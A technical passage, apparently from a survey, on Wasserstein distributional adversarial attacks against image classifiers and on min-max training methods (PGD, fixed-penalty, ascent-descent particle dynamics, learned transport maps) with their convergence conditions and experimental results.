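Like any attack, WDA gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. Its linear program finds the exact optimum over its list of candidate points, but the list may omit a closer misclassified point. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, better methods lowered the estimated accuracy under the same $W_2$ budget from 46.71% to 25.19%, and there is no evidence that 25.19% is the minimum.

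WDA's search misses some nearby errors. Under $W_\infty$, that network has 58.54% accuracy against WDA's search and 55.54% against AutoAttack, so at least 3% of the test images have an error within $\varepsilon$ that the search didn't find. Adding AutoAttack's results to the list of candidates could only strengthen the $W_2$ attack.

Overestimated distances also matter for images the attack does fool. If every estimated distance is 10% too long, the attacker's effective budget is $\varepsilon/1.1$.

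Bai and colleagues tested W-PGD on a case where they knew the maximum number of errors an attack could cause. They first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. It succeeded on all of them, with a root-mean-square distance of 0.000711 in the max norm. A $W_2$ adversary with that budget can therefore cause 1,000 errors. W-PGD with ReDLR caused 934. W-PGD took about 50 minutes and the Carlini–Wagner attack took 4.5 hours, but they ran on different GPUs.

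An upper bound on the damage has to come from somewhere else. Bai and colleagues derive an estimate from the sensitivity $\Upsilon$. Let $C$ be the average loss on correctly classified inputs and $M$ the average loss on misclassified ones. If turning a correct prediction into an error raises its loss by about $M-C$, then a total rise of $\varepsilon\Upsilon$ pays for a limited number of errors:

$$\text{loss of accuracy}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\varepsilon\Upsilon}{M-C}.$$

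The estimate needs only one pass of gradients. It took about half a second for 100 images with a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. But it is valid only as the budget tends to zero, and it assumes that the attack barely changes the distribution within each of the two groups. With a pointwise budget of 8/255, the accuracy of some networks under AutoAttack fell below the estimated lower bound.

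A guarantee would require a certified radius for each image, within which the network provably makes no error. Using these radii as the distances in WDA's second stage would never overstate the perturbation needed to cause an error, so the resulting error rate would be a true upper bound.

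## How are models trained against an adversarial distribution that keeps moving?

The trainer alternates between two updates. One moves the perturbed data towards higher loss for the current model, and the other changes the model to lower its loss on those data. Each change to the model moves the regions of high loss, so the worst distribution moves too. The methods in this section have convergence guarantees mainly when the penalty for moving data is so large that the attacker has a single best move, or when the attacker's particles cover the whole space from the start. There is little evidence that these methods make image classifiers more robust than PGD training does.

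### Why alternating updates can fail to settle

PGD training restarts the attack for every batch and throws the perturbations away after one update of the weights. A standard fact about maxima justifies that update. Let $x^*(\theta)$ be the worst perturbed input for a model with parameters $\theta$. If it is unique, then under mild smoothness conditions

$$\nabla_\theta\Big[\max_{x'}\ell(\theta,x')\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,x')\Big|_{x'=x^*(\theta)}.$$

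A small change in $\theta$ also shifts $x^*$, but that shift has no first-order effect on the loss because $x^*$ already maximizes it. The trainer can therefore treat the perturbed input as fixed while updating the weights. If the attack has stopped at a lower local maximum, the update reduces the loss there but may leave the worst-case loss unchanged.

A trainer could use less compute by keeping the perturbed inputs and moving them one step per model update, but the model and the attacker can then cycle without converging. Suppose the loss is $\theta x$, with one parameter and one input. The model moves $\theta$ at rate $-x$, and the attacker moves $x$ at rate $\theta$. The pair $(\theta,x)$ circles the origin, where neither side could gain by moving alone, and never reaches it. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the pair spirals outward, and its distance from the origin grows twelvefold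 in 500 steps.

Averaging the positions over time helps, since the average over a full circle is the origin. Penalizing the attacker for distance from the original input also helps. If that input is 0 and the penalty is $\lambda x^2$, the attacker's speed becomes $\theta-2\lambda x$ and the pair spirals inwards.

### A penalty large enough to leave one peak

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi built the training method they presented in 2018 on such a charge. For each input $x$ in a batch, the attacker runs gradient ascent on

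$$\ell(\theta,x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2,$$

and the trainer then updates $\theta$ at the point the attacker has reached. The penalty $\lambda$ stays fixed throughout training.

If $\lambda$ is large enough, this inner problem has a single peak. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is Lipschitz with constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm. Along any line, the second derivative of the loss is then at most $L$, while the penalty term contributes $-2\lambda$. The sum is negative everywhere if $\lambda>L/2$, so the objective is strongly concave and its gradient vanishes only at the maximum. Gradient ascent also gets there quickly. With a step size of $1/(2\lambda)$, the update simplifies to

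$$x'_{k+1}=x+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\nabla\ell(\theta,x'_k),$$

and each step multiplies the distance to the maximum by at most $L/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda=L$, ten steps reduce the error about a thousandfold.

This guarantee requires a weak attacker. Suppose the earlier loss, with a peak of 1 at 0.1 and a peak of 3 at 0.4, dips to 0.5 at 0.2. Rising from 0.5 to 3 over a distance of 0.2, starting with zero slope, requires a second derivative of at least 125 somewhere. Concavity then requires $\lambda>62.5$, so moving an input from 0 to the higher peak incurs a penalty of more than $62.5\times0.4^2=10$. The loss there is only 3, so the penalty that removes the false peak also keeps the attacker from moving to the true one.

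A fixed $\lambda$ also gives a budget that shrinks during training. At the attacker's optimum the displacement is $\nabla\ell(\theta,x')/(2\lambda)$, so smaller gradients mean smaller perturbations. In the logistic regression example with weights $(2,-3,1)$, $\lambda=2$ makes the attacker's objective concave. The attacker moves an input by 0.47 if the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.5 at the perturbed input, but by only 0.047 if that probability is 0.05. To keep the $W_2$ budget constant, a trainer has to lower $\lambda$ as the model improves, which may lose concavity.

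### Moving a distribution of inputs and a distribution of parameters

Sinha and colleagues' theory guarantees only that the model approaches a stationary point. *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023) turns the model into a distribution too, in order to get closer to a solution of the whole game.

Their main example is a network with one hidden layer. A hidden unit with input weights $b$ and output weight $a$ contributes $a f(b\cdot x)$, where $f$ is the activation function. A distribution $\nu$ over units then gives the prediction

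$$h_\nu(x)=\int a\,f(b\cdot x)\,d\nu(a,b).$$

This prediction is linear in $\nu$, so an equal mixture of two distributions of units gives the average of their predictions, whereas averaging the weights of two networks can give a network unlike either. Because the prediction is linear in $\nu$, the training objective is convex in $\nu$ for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the squared error.

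The adversary chooses a coupling $\pi$ of original examples $z=(x,y)$ and perturbed examples $z'=(x',y')$. Its first marginal must be the data distribution $\mu$. The game is

$$\min_\nu\;\max_{\pi:\,\pi_z=\mu}\;\mathcal U(\pi,\nu),\qquad \mathcal U(\pi,\nu)=\int\Big[\ell(h_\nu(x'),y')-\lambda\|z'-z\|^2\Big]d\pi(z,z').$$

Using a coupling simplifies the penalty to an average over pairs already chosen, so the payoff is linear in $\pi$. With only a perturbed distribution, computing $W_2^2$ requires finding the best pairing with the original data. The solutions are the same because an adversary's best response always uses a pairing that minimizes the penalty. The coupling also ties each perturbed example to its own origin. In the earlier example where two inputs traded places, $W_\infty$ didn't reflect how far each had moved, but the penalty on a coupling would still count the full distance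 for both.

Write $U_\pi(z,z')$ for the bracket above, which is the adversary's payoff for one pair. Write $U_\nu(\vartheta)$ for the first variation of $\mathcal U$ with respect to $\nu$, the rate at which the loss rises when a little more mass goes to the unit $\vartheta=(a,b)$. The two distributions evolve together:

$$\partial_t\pi=-\eta_t\,\mathrm{div}_{z'}\big(\pi\,\nabla_{z'}U_\pi\big)+\kappa\,\pi\,\big(U_\pi-\overline{U}_\pi(z)\big),$$

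$$\partial_t\nu=\eta_t\,\mathrm{div}_{\vartheta}\big(\nu\,\nabla_{\vartheta}U_\nu\big)-\kappa\,\nu\,\big(U_\nu-\overline{U}_\nu\big).$$

The divergence terms are Wasserstein gradient flows. They move perturbed examples up the gradient of the penalised loss and hidden units down the gradient of their own, at a rate set by $\eta_t$. The terms with $\kappa$ change a particle's mass without moving it. A perturbed example gains mass if its payoff is above $\overline U_\pi(z)$, the average over all perturbed versions of the same original, and loses mass if it is below. A hidden unit gains mass if it contributes less than average to the loss. The geometry that combines movement and mass change is called Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao.

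These equations keep the first marginal equal to $\mu$. The original example $z$ doesn't move, because the adversary's divergence term acts only on $z'$, and no mass passes between originals, because each average is over $z'$ for a fixed $z$.

Reweighting can shift an attacker's mass from a lower peak of the penalised loss to a higher one, provided some particle is already near the higher peak. Suppose one version of an image sits at the lower peak with 99% of the image's mass, and another sits at a peak where the penalised loss is higher by 2, with the remaining 1%. A pure $W_2$ flow would leave both where they are. Under reweighting, the ratio of the better version's mass to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{2\kappa t}$, so the two masses are equal when $\kappa t\approx2.3$.

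A computer runs the same dynamics with finitely many particles. Each original example has several perturbed versions, each with a position and a weight. At every iteration, the algorithm moves each version one gradient step, multiplies its weight by an exponential of its payoff, and then rescales the weights separately for each original example. It updates the model's particles the same way, with the signs reversed.

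### What the convergence theorems need

García Trillos and García Trillos first prove that, over any fixed period, the $W_1$ distance between the particle distributions and the exact solution of the equations tends to zero as the number of particles grows. The proof requires the payoff, its first variations and their gradients to be bounded and Lipschitz on bounded domains. Sigmoid and squared ReLU activations meet these conditions, but a plain ReLU does not. The starting sample also needs many perturbed versions of each original, because the equations depend on averages over the versions of each original. Drawing the same number of independent pairs would usually give only one version per original, making those averages meaningless.

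A pair of strategies is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its strategy alone. By the next theorem, if the payoff is convex in $\nu$ and concave in $\pi$, the time averages of the two distributions eventually form an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium for any $\epsilon>0$. As in the circling example, the averages can converge while the distributions keep moving.

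This result also requires the starting distributions to have positive density everywhere, which makes it much weaker than it sounds. Every perturbed version of every image, and every possible hidden unit, must be present from the beginning. With 784 pixels, one particle for each combination of dark and bright pixels would already take $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, particles per image.

The other condition limits $\eta_t$. Its integral over all time must be smaller than $\epsilon/(4(L+M)^2)$, where $M$ bounds the payoffs and gradients and $L$ is now their common Lipschitz constant. No particle moves faster than $M\eta_t$, so none can travel farther than $\epsilon/(16L)$ in total, and the payoff at its position changes by at most $\epsilon/16$. In this theorem, the Wasserstein part of the dynamics therefore contributes almost nothing, and convergence comes from reweighting particles that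 already cover the space.

With a large transport penalty, the adversary no longer needs such coverage. For smooth losses and activations and a convex set of inputs, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the squared gradient of the payoff at least proportional to the gap between the current payoff and that of the best attack. Under this Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, the attacker's gradient is zero only at a best attack. The adversary can then start from any coupling and follow its gradient flow, while the model moves $K$ times more slowly. For a large enough $K$, the time averages again reach an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The hidden units must still cover their whole space at the start and move very little.

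The MNIST experiment used four perturbed versions of each image and two complete convolutional networks as the model's particles, with $\lambda=10$, $\kappa=0.25$ and step sizes $\eta_t=0.1/(t+1)$. These step sizes add up to infinity, so they break the theorem's limit on movement. The published pseudocode also multiplies the reweighting by $\eta_t$, although the equations do not. Over about 3,750 batches, the factors $\eta_t\kappa$ add up to roughly 0.22, so a network whose loss stayed 1 below the other's would gain only about 25% in relative weight. The experiment must therefore have relied mainly on movement, although the theorem relies on reweighting.

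| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.41% | 0.68% |
| Ascent–descent, averaging the particles' weights over time | 96.34% | 62.21% |
| Ascent–descent, resampling from past networks | 93.53% | 58.49% |

In a test for an equilibrium, either the adversary or the networks stayed fixed while the other trained for five more epochs. With averaged weights, the loss changed by 0.21% when only the adversary trained and by 1.82% when only the networks trained. These small changes are consistent with an equilibrium, but gradient training starts from the current position and could miss a better strategy elsewhere.

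### Learning a map that moves the data

Perturbed copies of training images do not show how to perturb a new image. A transport map $T$ does, since it assigns a destination to every possible input. The training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\max_T\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\ell(\theta,T(x))-\lambda\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Flow-based distributionally robust optimization*. They proved that when the data have a density, searching over maps gives the same worst case as searching over all distributions with a $W_2$ penalty. The proof uses Brenier's theorem, which says that the way to move such data to another distribution with the least average squared distance is a map, which sends each point to a single destination.

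A flow model builds the map from many small moves. A neural network supplies a velocity $v(x,t)$, and each input follows $dx/dt=v(x,t)$ for a fixed time. A discrete version passes the input through a series of blocks, $x_l=x_{l-1}+f_l(x_{l-1})$, which amounts to taking Euler steps. In their 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues point out that the continuous map is invertible if the velocity field is regular, whereas the discrete version needs extra constraints. In both versions the network learns the velocity, so perturbing a new input doesn't require computing the classifier's gradient. They recommend such maps for stress tests of power grids, supply chains and portfolios, where planners want many samples of bad but plausible conditions.

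In *Worst-case generation*, Cheng and colleagues separate the attack from the learning of the map. Each training input $x_i$ has a particle $v_i$, which starts at $x_i$ and keeps its position from one batch to the next. For a batch of $m$ inputs, the updates are

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+\eta\big(\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v_i)-2\lambda(v_i-x_i)\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\tau}{m}\sum_i\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,v_i).$$

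Training runs in a single loop because the model is updated before the attack finishes. A separate network $T_\varphi$ learns to reproduce the particles' moves by minimising the average of $\|T_\varphi(x_i)-v_i\|^2$. It can learn from particles that are still moving, so the model, the particles and $T_\varphi$ are all updated together.

The convergence theorem covers the particles and the model, but not $T_\varphi$. It assumes that the loss has a Lipschitz gradient in $\theta$ and $v$ together, which excludes ReLU networks. It also assumes that, for every $\theta$ and $x$, the attacker's problem has a unique maximum and satisfies the PL condition with some constant $m_0>0$. Let $l$ be $2\lambda$ plus the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient. With suitable step sizes, the algorithm finds a model at which the gradient of the worst-case loss has norm at most $\delta$, within a number of iterations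 proportional to $l^3/(m_0^2\delta^2)$.

The bound gets worse as the penalty approaches the threshold for concavity. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input is at most 1. With $2\lambda=3$, the theorem gives $m_0=2$, $l=4$ and $r^2l=16$. With $2\lambda=1.1$, it gives $m_0=0.1$, $l=2.1$ and $r^2l\approx926$, so the bound is about 58 times larger.

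Cheng and colleagues stress that their theory also applies to weak penalties, where the inner problem is no longer concave, but in that case they assume the PL condition instead of deriving it. The condition fails for any penalised loss with a second, lower peak, because the gradient there is zero even though the penalised loss is below its maximum. Such peaks are the main obstacle to strong attacks on neural networks, so the theorem doesn't cover the hardest cases.

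They also analyse the reverse problem, in which the model adapts quickly and the data move slowly. The loss averaged over the moved data must then be strongly convex in $\theta$, but the loss on each example need not be. Networks with hidden units generally fail to meet this condition too, because swapping two units gives different weights with the same loss.

### What the learned maps did in experiments

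On a two-dimensional regression problem with 200 points, Cheng and colleagues compared the single loop with a method that solves the attacker's problem almost exactly before every model update. Both started from the same values and reached the same stationary point. At $\lambda=1$, the single loop took 751 iterations, each with one gradient computation for the particles. The other method took 752 iterations but needed 1,078 of these computations, so the single loop used about 30% fewer. The difference was modest because the other method started solving each attacker's problem from its previous solution and soon needed only about one gradient computation per iteration.

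The image experiments moved points in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to train the autoencoder | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Latent dimensions | 32 | 256 |
| Images used in the min–max training | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Batches of 500 images | 20,000 | 20,000 |
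| Updates per particle | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The gradient norms and the matching error fell steadily on both datasets. When the learned map moved test images not used in the min–max training, the decoded images changed gradually, and the classifier's predictions often changed with them. For MNIST digits, the path of a test image resembled the one the particle algorithm found for its nearest training image. This is direct evidence that the map generalises, although the displayed digits were the ones whose pixels changed most in each of five classes.

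Distances in the latent space have no fixed relation to pixel changes, so these attacks have no equivalent of an 8/255 budget. They can also turn one digit into a convincing example of another, which makes the original label wrong.

The matching step can also weaken an attack. Suppose two nearly identical inputs have particles at 0.4 and $-0.4$, each at a peak of the loss. A smooth map must send both inputs to nearly the same place, and the squared error is smallest at 0, where the loss may be low. Optimising separately for each input would avoid this problem, but it would give up the map's main advantage, producing a new worst-case sample with a single network evaluation.

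### Do harder data teach the next model more?

Training on adversarial data assumes that the examples a model does worst on are also useful for improving it. Liang tests this for linear models by moving the data along a Wasserstein gradient flow for many steps while keeping the model fixed, then training the model on the shifted data with fresh labels drawn at the new positions.

For regression, let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, $\theta_0$ the current ones and $\delta=\theta^*-\theta_0$ the part still to learn. If the noise has variance 1, the expected squared error at $x$ is $1+(x\cdot\delta)^2$, so the flow has velocity $2(x\cdot\delta)\delta$. Every input moves along $\delta$, and the input's direction approaches that of $\delta$ or $-\delta$ exponentially fast.

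Take $\theta^*=(1,1)$ and $\theta_0=(1,0)$, so that $\delta=(0,1)$. The model can learn almost nothing about the missing second weight from an input at $(1,0.01)$. With steps of 0.5, the flow doubles the input's second coordinate each time, and after ten steps the input is at $(1,10.24)$. Liang rescales the shifted inputs to length one before the model trains. One gradient step of size 0.5 on many copies of the rescaled input takes the weights to about $(1.10,0.99)$. The same step on the original input would leave them near $(1.01,0)$, so the attack has moved the input toward the most informative direction.

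The flow needs a small error to start from. If the data lie in a subspace and the model fits them perfectly there, $x\cdot\delta$ is zero for every input, so nothing moves.

For classification with the logistic loss, under Liang's conditions, the flow instead turns the inputs towards a direction perpendicular to $\theta^*$, along which the two labels are equally likely. Even a perfect model has its highest expected loss there. With the same two weight vectors, that direction is $(1,-1)$. At $(5,-5)$, the current model gives one label a probability of 99.3% although the true probability is 50%, and its expected loss is 2.51. In a simulation with 200 dimensions, the inputs lined up with their final direction after about 40 steps in regression and about 175 in classification.

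Liang calls the classification result a curse that traps later learning, because any fixed number of gradient steps leaves the component of the weights along $\theta^*$ unchanged in the limit. In the example, though, the model can still learn from the coin flips that the direction $(1,-1)$ is irrelevant, and enough training moves the weights from $(1,0)$ towards $(0.5,0.5)$. A model with weights $(0.5,0.5)$ has the same decision boundary as $\theta^*$, so it predicts the same labels. It is less confident than it should be because the shifted data don't show how strong the relationship is.

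Ordinary adversarial training differs from both cases because it limits the movement, keeps the original labels and repeats the cycle many times, so Liang's results do not predict whether it helps a deep network. They do show that whether training helps can depend on the loss function, and that a high loss can come from label noise as well as from a mistake the model could correct.

### Robustness and cost compared with PGD training

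One forward and backward pass through a network gives the gradients for both its input and its weights. Counting passes per image for each model update gives a rough comparison of cost:

| Training method | Passes per image and update | What a new input needs |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with $k$ steps | $k+1$ | A new attack |
| Fixed penalty (Sinha and colleagues), $k$ ascent steps | $k+1$ | A new attack |
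| Ascent–descent with 4 versions and 2 networks (García Trillos and García Trillos) | 8 | A new attack |
| Single loop with a learned map (Cheng and colleagues) | 1, plus training the map | One evaluation of the map |

The single loop seems to need far less computation per update than ten-step PGD, but the total also depends on how many updates training takes. Each particle in the MNIST experiment moved 10,000 times, while 100 epochs of ten-step PGD training would move each image 1,000 times.

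Stored particles may also work less well on a full dataset. With 1,000 images and batches of 500, each particle moves once every two model updates on average. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and batches of 128, about 390 model updates would pass between moves, so the particle's position would reflect an outdated model. Random crops and flips, which are common in image training, would also change the original image between moves.

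Neither paper gives a fair comparison of robustness. García Trillos and García Trillos compare their method only with ordinary training, which almost any form of adversarial training would beat under PGD. They report a step size of 0.04 for the test attack but no total budget, so the 62.21% cannot be compared with results for PGD-trained MNIST models. Cheng and colleagues' main image results are convergence curves and generated pictures, and do not include accuracy under attack.

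A fair comparison of the moving-distribution methods with PGD training would use the same network, images and total number of passes for each. It would also evaluate every model against attacks under both a pointwise and a $W_2$ budget, since a method that trains against an average budget may do better under one and worse under the other.
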